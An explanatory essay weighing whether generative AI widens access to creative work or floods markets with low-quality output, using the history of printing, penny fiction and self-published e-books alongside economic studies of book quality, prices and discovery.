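# Does generative AI open creative work to more people or flood markets with poor work? Precedents and evidence

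## Two claims about cheap creative tools, and how to test them

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video from a short written instruction. It reached a wide public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and people soon used such tools to draft novels, illustrate picture books and make songs. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new e-books on Amazon each month roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. Critics call much of the new material "slop", a dismissive word for low-effort AI output produced in bulk.

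Before generative AI, cheap printing, paperbacks, home recording and self-published e-books each led some observers to expect wider access and others to expect a flood of poor work. Both forecasts can be partly right, and right about different people, so it helps to specify what each one predicts.

### What each side predicts

The hopeful claim, democratisation, is that cheaper tools let more people make and publish work, and that audiences value some of what those people add. If it is true, readers get a wider choice, including books for audiences too small to interest a publisher. Newcomers can bypass the gatekeepers, meaning the publishers, editors, labels and shops that decide which works reach the public. Established creators face more competition, but they can use the tools too, and the market may grow.

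*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues from demand. Everyone would gladly read or watch some things that nobody makes because the audience could never repay the cost. When production costs almost nothing, it can be worth serving a tiny audience. The paper extends this defence to slop, which it describes as typically looking more competent than it is, taking far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and being easy to mass-produce. It also asks why slop keeps spreading if it has so little value. The paper's own point about costs suggests an answer, because someone who spends ten minutes on a book can profit from a handful of buyers, even disappointed ones. The spread of slop therefore does not show that anyone is glad to have it.

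The pessimistic claim, saturation, is that the added work is mostly unwanted and makes good work harder to find, fund or earn from. *Digitization of Media Industries* (Conversable Economist, 2017) summed up an earlier version, in which piracy ruins the good producers and cheap ones fill the market with "drivel and trash". On this view, readers spend more time sifting and more money on works they regret buying. Newcomers can publish easily but find it harder than before to get noticed. Established creators suffer dilution, meaning that each work earns less or is seen less because the number of works grows faster than demand, and some eventually give up.

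The claim that AI will flood creative markets has reached copyright law. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for the kinds of works used in training. Authors would face more competition, and audiences would have more trouble finding their books. The Office acknowledged that this idea was legally "uncharted territory," and the advocacy group Public Knowledge called it unsupported in *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*. Judges also disagree. In June 2025, Vince Chhabria, ruling in a suit by authors against Meta, expected a flood of AI books to hurt the typical human-written romance or spy novel. In a similar suit against Anthropic, William Alsup reasoned that copyright does not exist to protect authors from competition.

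Slater and Sinnreich (2025), in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and 'Market Floods'*, think history contradicts Chhabria. Publishers once feared that paperbacks would drive serious hardcover authors out of the market, but successful authors earned extra money from paperback rights. Film studios feared the videocassette, which then gave them a rental business. (Slater worked on public policy at Google until 2022, and Google has a stake in the answer.) The examples show that a market flood need not ruin a whole industry. They are much weaker evidence about the typical author, because the writers who collected paperback royalties had already succeeded.

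The two sides also agree on a good deal. Someone who believes in democratisation can accept that nine in ten of the new works are bad, so counting bad works does little to settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about how the bad works affect everything else, and about how many good ones come with them.

### Making, publishing and finding

"Cheap creative tools" can save time, money or effort in at least three ways. They can make it easier to produce a work, which may take months at a desk or hours in a studio. They can make it easier to publish, which used to mean paying for copies, shipping them and persuading a gatekeeper to take the risk. They can also make the work easier to find, which otherwise requires creators to promote it and readers to spend time searching and screening.

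| Change | Making a work | Publishing it | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Little changed | Much cheaper copies | Little changed |
| E-books | Little changed | Much cheaper: no publisher, printing or shipping | Somewhat easier, through reader ratings |
| Digital music | Cheaper recording; composing much as before | Much cheaper | Somewhat easier, through online reviews and streaming |
| Generative AI | Much cheaper | Little changed, since it already cost almost nothing | In dispute |

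The rows for e-books and music draw on *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017). Under the old system, an industry body estimated that bringing a new artist's album to market cost about $1 million. By the 2010s, a musician could make a passable recording with a cheap microphone and a computer, then pay about $10 to put a song on iTunes. Authors could upload a manuscript to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, and sell it in many countries. Waldfogel concedes that promotion remained a challenge in both trades, even though online reviews and ratings covered far more works than newspapers or radio had.

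The earlier digital tools mainly made publishing cheaper. Music is a partial exception because recording got cheaper too, but somebody still had to write the song, just as self-published novelists in 2012 still had to write their novels. That work acted as a crude filter, because a person who has spent a year on a manuscript usually believes in it, rightly or not. Generative AI weakens the filter by reducing the work of writing itself.

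Precedents such as e-books can prove only so much about AI, because AI may also change what people write. E-books brought to market more of what people were already willing to write. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that AI could give some ability to people who lack it, and could either help skilled writers or replace part of what they do. Any of these effects would change the quality of the works, which a cheaper way of selling them need not do.

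### Why more attempts can produce more successes

The best argument for quantity starts from uncertainty about which works will succeed. In *Creative Industries* (2000), the economist Richard Caves wrote that in film, music, theatre and publishing, nobody can be sure whether consumers will like a work until all the money has been spent on it. He called this the "nobody knows" property, after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about Hollywood that nobody knows anything.

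Taken literally, the slogan goes too far. Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, noted that publishers and studios still spend heavily on forecasting, and sensibly so, because even slightly better judgment about which projects are good is worth a lot when projects are expensive. Gatekeepers know something about which projects are good, but they also make many mistakes.

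Waldfogel turns this into a small model. A gatekeeper estimates a proposed book's appeal, with some error, and releases the book if the estimate exceeds the cost of bringing it out. If gatekeepers never erred, a fall in that cost would add only books less appealing than any on the old list, and readers would gain a little from the wider choice. But if gatekeepers err, some of the books they would have turned down are hits, and a lower cost lets those through along with the failures. Waldfogel compares this to buying more lottery tickets, and cites estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of new creative products earn back their costs. He and Luis Aguiar have estimated the value of such surprise successes in recorded music.

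The argument holds only if each extra work has a real chance of success. Ten thousand near-copies of one puzzle book, all made from similar instructions, give readers hardly more chance of a surprise than the first copy did. Reimers and Waldfogel make the same point statistically. If AI books are poor on average and vary little in quality, none of them will be among the best, however many there are.

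### Percentiles, rank positions and a worked example

The cutoff for "the best works" can be a percentile, such as the top 1 percent, or a rank, such as the 10th-best work. Among 1,000 works the two cutoffs are the same, but among 3,000 works the top 1 percent extends to the 30th best.

Suppose 1,000 works come out in a year, and their quality scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 10 works score above 2.33 and about 100 score above 1.28. Now suppose a cheap tool raises the total to 3,000 works. In one scenario, 3,000 new works with mean −0.5 replace the original 1,000. In another, the original 1,000 remain and 2,000 works with mean −0.75 join them. Scores in each group are still normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

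| Works on offer | Average | Start of the top 10 percent | 10th best | 100th best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| 3,000 replace them | −0.5 | 0.78 | 2.21 | 1.33 |
| Original 1,000 plus 2,000 weaker works | −0.5 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 1.46 |

Average quality falls by the same amount in both versions, so people who sample new releases at random would rate them equally lower in each. The top 10 percent also gets worse in both. But a reader who looks only at the ten best works is worse off in the replacement case and slightly better off in the other.

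In the replacement case, the larger number of works raises quality from about 60th place downward, but not above it. Very high scores are rare in a normal distribution and a lower mean makes them rarer, so tripling the number of works does not fully make up the difference at the very top. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this effect by simulating 200,000 works before AI and a million after it, again with the later mean half a standard deviation lower. According to their caption, the 200th-best work improves, but with the numbers they give, the expected improvement starts somewhere past 700th place.

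If the old works stay available and are still as good, adding new ones cannot lower the quality at any rank, whether or not quality follows a bell curve. For example, last year's tenth-best book and at least nine that match or beat it are still on sale, so this year's tenth best cannot be worse. But the added works may not raise the quality at a given rank either. If the 2,000 added works have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, practically none of them reaches the top 100, and the quality of the 10th and 100th best stays the same.

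In the example, with a standard deviation of 1, the added works make up about 27 of the top 100 but fewer than two of the top ten. A flood of mostly weaker work could open the middle of the market to newcomers while leaving the very top mostly unchanged.

### How readers could still lose

If the good works survive and stay as good, the mere presence of bad ones doesn't harm readers. One way readers could still lose is through congestion, when extra works make search and screening so much harder that a reader gives up before she reaches a good book.

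Deception is another. A shopper who thinks a machine-written travel guide was written by someone who has been there pays for something she did not want. Amazon requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated content but, as Reimers and Waldfogel note, does not tell shoppers.

The amount of good work may not stay fixed either. New competing work could lead existing creators to produce less or leave, which economists call crowding out. That would move the market from the bottom row of the table toward the middle one. Creators who stay, including those who adopt the tools, might also try less hard.

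*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on effort in which 219 professional and student artists each drew two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. In August and September 2024, 168 of them drew the first without AI and the second with access to an image generator, while the other 51 worked without AI both times. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Expert raters, who did not know which artists had used AI, scored snapshots of the work at 15-minute intervals. Artists who used the tool reached the same quality in 15 minutes that had taken them 60 minutes without it. After about an hour, further work barely improved their pictures. Many stopped at that point, and 77 percent spent less time than on their first picture.

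The drop in effort looks solid, but the evidence that AI harmed quality looks weak. About 36 percent of the artists scored lower with AI than without it, whereas about half would have done so if AI made no difference and only luck separated the two drawings. Average quality rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and the share of high-quality pictures went up. The experiment also tested artists who used AI, so it cannot show whether artists who refuse to use it become discouraged when the market fills with cheap competition.

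### A formal argument for congestion

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, offer a mathematical version of the saturation claim. Each buyer in their model gets this much benefit from a work:

benefit = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the work's quality, θ is how much the buyer cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is the penalty for clutter, which grows with D, the volume of AI content on the market. η sets the scale, and β measures how much clutter bothers buyers. The penalty applies to every buyer, including those who never buy an AI work.

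Cheaper AI production then lowers prices, which helps buyers, but it also raises D, which hurts all of them. Someone deciding whether to release another AI book has no reason to consider the trouble it causes other sellers' customers. Zhang and Zhang conclude that once buyers' sensitivity, β, passes a threshold, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare (the combined gains of buyers and producers) even as prices fall. They propose a tax on each unit of AI output equal to the clutter it adds, or a label for verified human work that would make searching easier.

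The logic is sound enough, but a result of this kind is nearly guaranteed, because a penalty subtracted from everyone's benefit will eventually exceed that benefit if its multiplier, β, can be as large as you like. Whether this would happen in a real bookshop depends on how large β is there, which the model does not estimate. Zhang and Zhang chose their values, and they describe the β of 2.0 used in their simulations as calibrated to produce a curve in which welfare first rises and then falls. In their baseline comparison of the market before and after AI, total welfare more than triples, and the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4 to 48.2 percent. With β at 0.5, welfare keeps rising as AI content spreads. It falls sharply only when β is 2.5 or higher.

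One step in the proof, in which the buyers who care most about quality leave the market as clutter grows, is also doubtful. Clutter imposes the same penalty on every buyer, so the people who care least about quality should leave first, because they have the least to lose. The general conclusion doesn't depend on this step, since a large enough penalty outweighs a price cut regardless of who leaves first.

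A bigger worry is that the model bases clutter on how much AI content exists, but shoppers are harmed only by the content they see. A terrible book on page 300 of the search results doesn't affect them. Ranking, reviews and recommendations all affect β, and they differ between shops. The model is best read as a precise description of what someone would have to measure.

### Measurements that would separate the claims

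A good first test is to compare the 10th, 100th and 500th best new works of one period with the works at the same ranks in another, within one genre. Averages and percentiles can't be used to distinguish the two claims, because under either one they fall whenever weak works arrive. Researchers seldom observe quality directly, so they usually measure usage, meaning how much people buy, read or rate a work. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel adjust every book to the same age. Usage can also fall when quality hasn't. If readers have a fixed amount of time, spreading it over more books lowers the usage of each one.

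The effort of finding a good book needs separate evidence, because the usual measure of readers' gains leaves it out. Economists summarise those gains as consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. In the simplest version that Reimers and Waldfogel set out, it is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where δ is the appeal of each book and the sum runs over all the books on sale. Every book adds a positive amount to the sum, however bad it is. Their fuller version shares this property, so the calculation can measure how much AI books add to readers' choice but could never show a loss from clutter. Detecting such a loss would require data on how people shop, most of which shops hold. Signs of it would include longer searches, more samples opened before buying, and more refund requests. Readers might also retreat to familiar authors, which would be particularly bad for newcomers.

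Evidence about established creators has to cover what they earn and whether they quit, as well as how much they produce. Reimers and Waldfogel group authors by the date of their first book and check whether those who started before ChatGPT now publish more or less than authors normally do at that stage of their careers. This is a fair test of whether people have stopped writing but a poor one of whether they can live on it, since an author whose books each earn less may respond by writing more of them. Surveys of working authors' incomes are also incomplete because they leave out those who quit, who are the people the saturation claim is about.

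Researchers need to follow newcomers for several years, because a rise in first books shows only that publishing is easy. Waldfogel proposes a more demanding test for earlier digital tools, which is whether works that the old gatekeepers would have rejected make up a growing share of successes. The equivalent for AI is to group authors by the year of their first book and compare how many in each group reach a given sales rank, or find readers for a second book, within the same number of years. Both the number who succeed and the success rate matter. If debuts tripled and the number of debut authors who found an audience rose by a third, more newcomers would succeed than before, but each one's chance of success would fall by more than half.

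## Cheap print: complaints about too many books, 1450 to 1900

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. His metal type let a printer set any page, print hundreds of copies, and reuse the letters for the next. In 1483, a press in Florence produced 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues* for what a scribe there charged to make three, according to Our World in Data.

Nobody kept sales ranks or reader ratings in the fifteenth century, so historians can apply the tests described above only loosely. They do have rough figures for book numbers and prices, and a good record of what people hoped and feared. For example, Giovanni Andrea de Bussi, a bishop who called printing a "holy art" in 1468, thought that even the poorest could now build a library.

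### Bad books and too many books

In 1473 or 1474, Filippo de Strata, a Dominican friar near Venice, asked the Doge, the head of the Venetian state, to ban printing. The city's presses were then about five years old and had issued 176 editions. Filippo complained that printers rushed out texts full of errors, and that people who barely spoke proper Italian would study these texts and think themselves fit to teach Latin. He also feared that cheap love poetry would corrupt its readers and that crude translations of the Bible would encourage the ignorant to interpret it for themselves. The historian Alexander Lee describes the plea in *The war against printing*, published in Engelsberg Ideas.

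Only some of Filippo's complaints were about quality. Ovid was a fine poet, and Filippo objected mostly to who would be reading him. Filippo also had a personal interest, since his convent was proud of its manuscripts and he copied books himself. He accused the printers, many of them German, of coming to Italy to put scribes out of work.

But he was right about the errors. In 1471 a printer in Bologna brought out a wildly inaccurate edition of Ovid. Readers prized it because it was the first, while a much better edition, printed in Rome a few months later, sank into obscurity.

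Half a century later, in 1525, the Dutch scholar Desiderius Erasmus added a longer list of complaints about printers to *Festina Lente*, his essay on the proverb "make haste slowly". He wrote that some printers would rather leave six thousand mistakes in a good book than pay someone to correct it. He was especially annoyed that the law punished merchants who sold falsely labelled cloth but not printers who promised careful editing on the title page and delivered a text full of errors.

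Erasmus then turned to a problem that better proofreading would not solve. New books were flying everywhere "in swarms", and he thought their number did harm even when an individual book had something worth knowing. Readers like novelty, so they would neglect the ancient authors, whom he considered the best. He also thought that so many slanderous and seditious pamphlets were appearing that the benefit of wholesome books was lost. This last complaint, which concerns both quality and quantity, comes closest to the modern claim that poor work saturates the market.

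By the middle of the sixteenth century, scholars were complaining in writing that there were too many books. Blair (2003), in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, quotes the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner, who complained in 1545 of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to act. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet warned that the growing number of books could return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, unless somebody separated the books worth keeping from those to throw away.

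Gessner and Baillet were both introducing works meant to help readers cope with the number of books, and expressing alarm helped to justify buying those works. Gessner's was a catalogue of all known books. Baillet's was a collection of judgments on authors that had reached nine volumes and was only half finished.

People complained about having too many books well before print. Vincent of Beauvais, who compiled a huge encyclopedia in 1255, wrote that there were too many books, too little time and too weak a memory to retain them all. The Roman philosopher Seneca had mocked people who collected more books than they could read. If scholars felt swamped when scribes copied every book by hand, that feeling is a poor measure of how many books there are or how much harm they do.

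### Output, prices and readers

The standard estimates of book output come from *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, by the historians Buringh and Van Zanden (2009). They estimate that Western Europe produced about 3 million printed books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. Using their data, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calculates that output doubled about every 104 years before the printing press and about every 43 years afterwards.

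To get these numbers, Buringh and Van Zanden counted titles, mostly from library catalogues, and multiplied them by cautious guesses at the size of each print run. They made no allowance for books that have vanished entirely, and describe their figures as lower bounds. The missing items probably include much of what the critics disliked most, since libraries had less reason to keep fliers than Bibles. In sixteenth-century Venice, pamphlets and fliers were the print that ordinary people could most easily get (Salzberg 2008, *From Printshop to Piazza*).

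Book prices fell more slowly than the cost of making a copy. The economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, writing for the LSE, found that prices dropped by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 percent after adjusting for content and format. Over a hundred years, those rates compound to falls of about 90 percent and 80 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019), which summarises their data, the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's. Competition contributed substantially, with prices falling by 25 percent when another printing firm entered a city.

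It was a long time before the poor man Bussi described could afford a library. A five-volume Aristotle printed in Venice in 1498 cost 15 to 20 guilders, about as much as a good saddle horse, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017). A journeyman earned about one guilder a month. The early gains went largely to people who already owned books. Blair reports that a typical French royal magistrate had about sixty books in the late fifteenth century. A hundred years later the essayist Montaigne had about a thousand, which was exceptional even then.

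The audience for print did widen later. Almost all the earliest printed books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s printers were issuing both popular and scholarly works in the languages people spoke. Nearly every English book of the late 1400s was religious, but the range of topics grew sharply after 1500.

It is harder to say how many people learned to read because books got cheaper. Buringh and Van Zanden plausibly attribute the growth in book output to lower prices and higher literacy. But they estimated literacy rates from book consumption, using prices and an assumption about how demand responds to price, as Our World in Data's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"* explains. Those rates therefore aren't independent evidence that cheap books created readers.

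Evidence that readers valued the extra books is also indirect. Baten and van Zanden, in *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth*, note that publishers brought out new editions of works that people considered important, sometimes repeatedly. Re-editions are therefore a reasonable sign of value, since few printers would pay to reissue a book that had not sold. By the late eighteenth century the Dutch were publishing 538 titles a year per million inhabitants and the British 198. The most useful figure would be the share of new books that reached a second edition, but these totals combine first editions with later ones, so that share cannot be calculated from them.

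Printing had mixed results for the people who made books. Scribes kept finding work for decades after the first presses opened, and one Cretan scribe, Zacharias Callierges, became a printer and then returned to copying by hand when the press failed. In Italy, professors' median pay had been no better than a skilled worker's, but their salaries rose sharply after printing arrived, most of all in scientific fields. Dittmar and Seabold think print enlarged the market for ideas and so raised the value of people who were good at producing them.

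New printers fared much worse. Of the about 100 printing houses that worked in Venice up to 1490, only 23 were active in the following decade, and 10 survived to the end of the century.

### How readers learned to sort

Readers and publishers responded to the abundance of books with better ways of finding information. Blair traces the alphabetical index and several kinds of reference book to the thirteenth century, so print spread these tools more than it created them.

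Even a tool as simple as the index took time to develop. When Erasmus published his collection of proverbs in Venice in 1508, the printer supplied a list of 257 subject headings in no particular order. One owner numbered the headings and wrote out an alphabetical index to them by hand. The Basel edition of 1515 included an equivalent printed index. Buyers evidently wanted indexes, because printers began to advertise them on title pages, occasionally in books that had no index.

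A catalogue helps readers learn that a book exists but does little to help them choose among books. Gessner's, the first serious attempt to list every book, came out about 95 years after Gutenberg set up his press. To choose, readers needed other people's opinions, and the book review appeared only in the late seventeenth century, more than two hundred years after the press. The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller later claimed to have written 9,000 reviews in 31 years (Delbourgo 2011, *Too Much to Know*). By comparison, Amazon already had star ratings when it began selling Kindle e-books in 2007.

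A printer's reputation guided buyers faster but was easier to abuse. The scholar-printer Aldus Manutius put a dolphin and an anchor on his title pages, and educated buyers across Europe came to trust the mark. Erasmus wrote that Aldus had made Venice so famous for good books that the city's name alone helped sell a book. Less careful Venetian printers exploited this, and in his view no other city produced more error-ridden texts.

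Venice left printing almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed Andrea Navagero to revise books before publication. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, the main purpose at first was to secure correct editions that would sell. Filippo had asked the state to act forty years earlier, although he wanted something more drastic.

Public libraries took longer still. Early plans for them are among the sixteenth-century responses to overload in a list by Blair, quoted in Infostory's *Information Overload in the 16th Century* (2010), but the British Parliament did not let towns raise a local tax for them until 1850.

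Many of the sorting tools were enormous books that added to the excess of print. The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel complained in 1638 that one reference work cost 70 florins before binding and that such volumes rarely contained what he was looking for. Other scholars thought dictionaries and summaries were making people lazy. Buyers seem to have disagreed, since Ambrogio Calepino's dictionary, first printed in 1503, went through about 150 more editions by 1785.

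### Steam presses and penny fiction

Printing got much cheaper again in the nineteenth century. *The Times* of London began using a steam-powered press in 1814, and machines were soon making paper in continuous rolls. British publishers sold serial stories of crime and horror, which critics named "penny dreadfuls", for a penny an instalment. In 1860 the American firm of Beadle launched its dime novels, short adventure tales at ten cents each.

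Complaints now focused less on overworked scholars than on the wrong people reading the wrong things, which had also worried Filippo. In *Traps for the Young* (1883), the American anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock argued that cheap stories led children into crime. When thirteen-year-old Robert Coombes killed his mother in east London in 1895, newspapers emphasized the penny dreadfuls in the house. But so many boys read penny dreadfuls that finding some in a murderer's home was almost no evidence that they had influenced him.

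In "The Unknown Public" (1858), the novelist Wilkie Collins described reading a stack of penny journals that he guessed had three million readers, nearly all of them unknown to the literary world. He found the stories dull and much alike, but he expected these readers to learn to tell good fiction from bad, and thought the best writers would one day find their largest audience among them.

Collins was at least right that the audience would keep growing. In 1841 about a third of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark because they could not write their names. By 1900 only about 3 percent did. Schools deserve most of the credit, but penny papers gave people with little money something to read. Some of what these papers printed is still read. Robert Louis Stevenson's *Treasure Island* first appeared in 1881 as a serial in *Young Folks*, a cheap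 weekly paper for children, alongside stories that hardly anyone remembers now.

### Were the critics wrong?

There are several problems with using this history to dismiss today's worries about AI. People often mock the monks and moralists who said that cheap books would ruin everything, and argue that because civilisation survived, the worries about AI must be equally silly.

The critics got a fair amount right. Printers did turn out many bad texts. Filippo feared that lay people would start interpreting the Bible for themselves, and within fifty years they were doing so all over Germany, though whether that was a harm depends on one's religion. Dittmar and Seabold found that Protestant ideas spread more in cities where several printers had been competing.

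The surviving books also make the period look better than it was. Libraries and publishers have spent centuries preserving and reprinting the best of them, so a modern reader who thinks of sixteenth-century printing thinks of Erasmus and not of a botched Ovid. A fair comparison would set everything on sale today against everything on a bookseller's stall in 1525, much of which is gone, and not just against the books that survived. Survivorship also hides a loss the critics cared about, the good books that found no printer or no readers because worse ones reached them first. The Roman Ovid is known only because scholars later compared the two editions.

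The period does show that poor work and valued work can both increase greatly at the same time. Erasmus is a good witness because he had no wish to flatter the trade. In the essay in which he raged at printers, he also predicted that Aldus, if left in peace, could within a few years give scholars every good surviving author in four languages, in full and correct texts. Some gains came much later, such as the book reviews of 1680, which were no help to readers who bought corrupt texts in 1480. The record does not establish that the share of good work rose, or that the gains came soon enough to help early readers.

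Unlike generative AI, printing also left the writing to people, although they had some shortcuts. Gessner recommended buying two copies of a book and cutting out passages instead of copying them by hand, and some of the thickest reference works probably relied heavily on cut-out passages. But a person still had to find the passages and decide where to put them.

A printer also had to pay for paper and labour before selling any copies. Many Venetian presses failed or came close to bankruptcy in the slump of 1472–73, after printing more books than people would buy. That risk put some limit on how much unwanted work printers could produce. Someone who uploads an AI-written e-book has no unsold stock to pay for and can upload another the same day.

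## Self-published e-books, 2007 to 2022

Amazon began selling its Kindle e-reader in November 2007. That year it also launched Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), which let authors sell their own e-books alongside publishers' books in Amazon's store, without paying a fee or persuading an editor. Rejected authors had long been able to pay a "vanity press" to print their books, but they usually ended up with a few boxes of copies to hand out to friends, according to *The Kindle Effect* (Alsever, 2016).

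KDP also paid authors a larger share. Amazon gives them 35 to 70 percent of an e-book's revenue, depending on the price, and since 2010 a book has generally had to cost at least $2.99 to earn the higher rate. By Alsever's figures, traditionally published authors kept 15 to 25 percent. The crime novelist J. A. Konrath, a prominent advocate of self-publishing, put the author's share under a traditional e-book contract at 14.9 percent in *Ebooks Ain't A Bubble* (2011). He seems to have taken a quarter of the publisher's 70 percent, minus an agent's 15 percent fee. At the 70 percent rate, a self-published e-book priced at $2.99 earned its author about $2.09, and by Konrath's figure a publisher would have had to charge about $14 for the author to earn as much. Self-publishers could therefore charge much less than publishers without earning less per copy.

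Authors could upload a book for free, but preparing it properly often cost money. By 2016 one Seattle firm charged $10,000 to $30,000 for a package of editing, design and marketing advice. Many authors published without such help, and readers soon noticed.

### Fears of the slush pile

In Salon's *When anyone can be a published author* (2010), the critic Laura Miller asked whether the public was "prepared to meet the slush pile", the trade's name for unsolicited manuscripts sent to publishers and agents. She wrote that most people had no idea how much slush there was or how terrible most of it was. She allowed that perhaps one manuscript in 10,000 was a gem, but thought that finding it could take more effort than it was worth. Editors who read slush all day come to expect the worst of every new manuscript. Miller feared that ordinary readers would develop the same "slush fatigue" and might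 give up, since discovering a good book would not advance their careers.

To support this, she cited Bowker, a company that tracks the book trade, which counted 764,448 titles published outside traditional channels in 2009. If two-thirds of them were meant for general readers, someone reading one page a minute without sleeping would need almost a year to read just the first pages. The arithmetic is right, but readers don't choose books by sampling every one. Her guess of one gem in 10,000 implies about 76 good books that year, which would be a real gain if readers could find them without opening the rest.

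In the longer run, Miller expected bloggers and other amateur critics to take over the sorting and show much the same favouritism as editors. She also expected sales to concentrate on a few famous names, because people who face too many choices tend to buy what everyone else is buying. She thought the eventual system would be not much better than the old one and hoped it would be not much worse. She worried most about how long readers would flounder before the new gatekeepers arrived.

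Konrath thought the danger was exaggerated, but he raised a good precedent for it, the North American video game crash of 1983, when bad games flooded the market and customers stopped buying. He argued that this would not happen to e-books because online shops had unlimited space and already made the worthy books easy to find, and because authors did not have to risk money on development or advertising. In July 2011 he wrote in a post called "The Tsunami of Crap" that readers "aren't the ones perpetuating this stupid myth" (quoted in The Book Designer's *This Week in the Blogs, July 3*, 2011).

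Some of Konrath's other arguments were weaker. He was selling 1,000 e-books a day and calculated that he would need 41 years to reach all 15 million Kindle owners. One commenter on his blog objected that this assumes every Kindle owner reads his kind of book. It also ignores other authors trying to reach the same people. In September 2011 Konrath added that the number of e-reading devices was growing much faster than the number of e-books, with about 150,000 new e-books a year by his estimate. That probably helped early self-publishers a great deal, but people don't have more time to read because they own a Kindle. The boom in dedicated e-readers also ended. According to survey figures in Peukert and Reimers (2018), *Digital Disintermediation and Efficiency in the Market for Ideas*, the share of American adults who owned one fell in 2015, although more people were buying tablets.

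Another novelist, Brown, gave a better reply in *The eBook Tsunami of Crap is Crap*, arguing that shoppers never see most of the books on sale. A web page shows about a dozen books, and Brown guessed that a customer sees fewer than 200 in one visit. Finding a book that looks interesting takes minutes and reading it takes far longer, so most people have more books waiting than they can read. This is a good answer to the fear that readers will have to sort through masses of bad books, but it should reassure new authors much less, since their books have to be among the few that a customer sees.

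### Spam before AI

In June 2011 Reuters reported on people who, unlike the bad writers Miller had imagined, published e-books without wanting to write. The Los Angeles Times ran the story as *Spam is clogging Amazon's Kindle* (2011). Some of these publishers bought "private label rights" to ready-made text, which sellers license cheaply to many customers at once, and reformatted it as e-books that often sold for 99 cents. A DVD set called Autopilot Kindle Cash was advertised as teaching people to publish 10 to 20 books a day without writing a word. Others copied a book that was selling well and gave it a new title and cover. Shayne Parkinson, a historical novelist in New Zealand, found her first novel on sale under another author's name.

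Looking back on her worries about slush, Miller wrote in Salon (2011), "How innocent those days seem now!" But Reuters did not estimate what share of Kindle books were spam, and E-Commerce Times' *Kindle Self-Published E-Books Doused by Waves of Spam* noted that the report gave few specifics. Spam also had not yet flooded the store for the Nook, a rival e-reader. An analyst told Reuters that the Nook's owner, Barnes & Noble, might be screening submissions more strictly, or that spammers might prefer Amazon's larger audience.

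Techdirt's *Kindle Spam Is A Filter Issue, Not A Spam Issue* (2011) argued that Amazon needed better filters. That is reasonable for readers, but spammers can attack the filters too. In *Ebook Fraud*, the security expert Bruce Schneier described how they used multiple identities to give their own books good reviews, and relisted a book under a new name if it got a bad review. Better filters also do little for an author whose novel someone has already stolen and sold.

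These schemes are the closest precedent for AI-written books, because they removed the work of writing as well as the cost of publishing. But private label books were copies of each other, and Amazon told Reuters that it had processes to detect and remove "undifferentiated versions". A chatbot can word every book differently, so a check for duplicates would catch far fewer AI-written books.

### How many books, and at what price

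Sources agree that the number of titles rose sharply, but their counts differ widely. Albert Greco, a publishing expert at Fordham University, told Reuters that American "nontraditional" titles had risen from fewer than 33,000 in 2002 to 1.33 million in 2009 and almost 2.8 million in 2010. His figure for 2009 is much higher than the Bowker count that Miller used. The category also included companies that reprint out-of-copyright books on demand, so the totals greatly overstate the number of new authors. Traditional publishers' output also rose, from about 215,000 titles in 2002 to 316,000 in 2010.

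Waldfogel and Reimers (2015) found in *Storming the gatekeepers* that the number of self-published works had grown by almost 300 percent since 2006 and had overtaken the number of traditionally published works.

Self-published output remained high after this surge. Bowker counted almost 1.7 million self-published books in 2018, far more than at the start of the decade. That count leaves out an unknown number of Kindle books, because Amazon does not require e-books to have an ISBN, the standard identifying number that Bowker uses. An interview that the American Economic Association published about Waldfogel's 2017 article raised the possibility that people were releasing a backlog of books they had written years before and could never publish. If part of the surge had come from such a backlog, output should have fallen once it was cleared, but it did not.

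Waldfogel and Reimers also found that book prices fell by 10 to 15 percent in four years, and that the lower prices were worth $2 to 3 billion a year to consumers. As a rough illustration, if people spend $20 billion a year on books, a price cut of 10 to 15 percent saves them $2 to 3 billion on the books they already buy.

The $2 to 3 billion gain measures the benefit of cheaper books, and the benefit of having more books to choose from would be additional. Only part of the gain can be credited to new authors, because e-books cost less to produce and deliver whoever publishes them, and readers would save the same money if the old publishers sold the same books more cheaply. Competition from 99-cent novels may well have pushed prices down further. Data on which books readers bought are better evidence of whether they wanted the added ones.

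### The bestsellers that publishers missed

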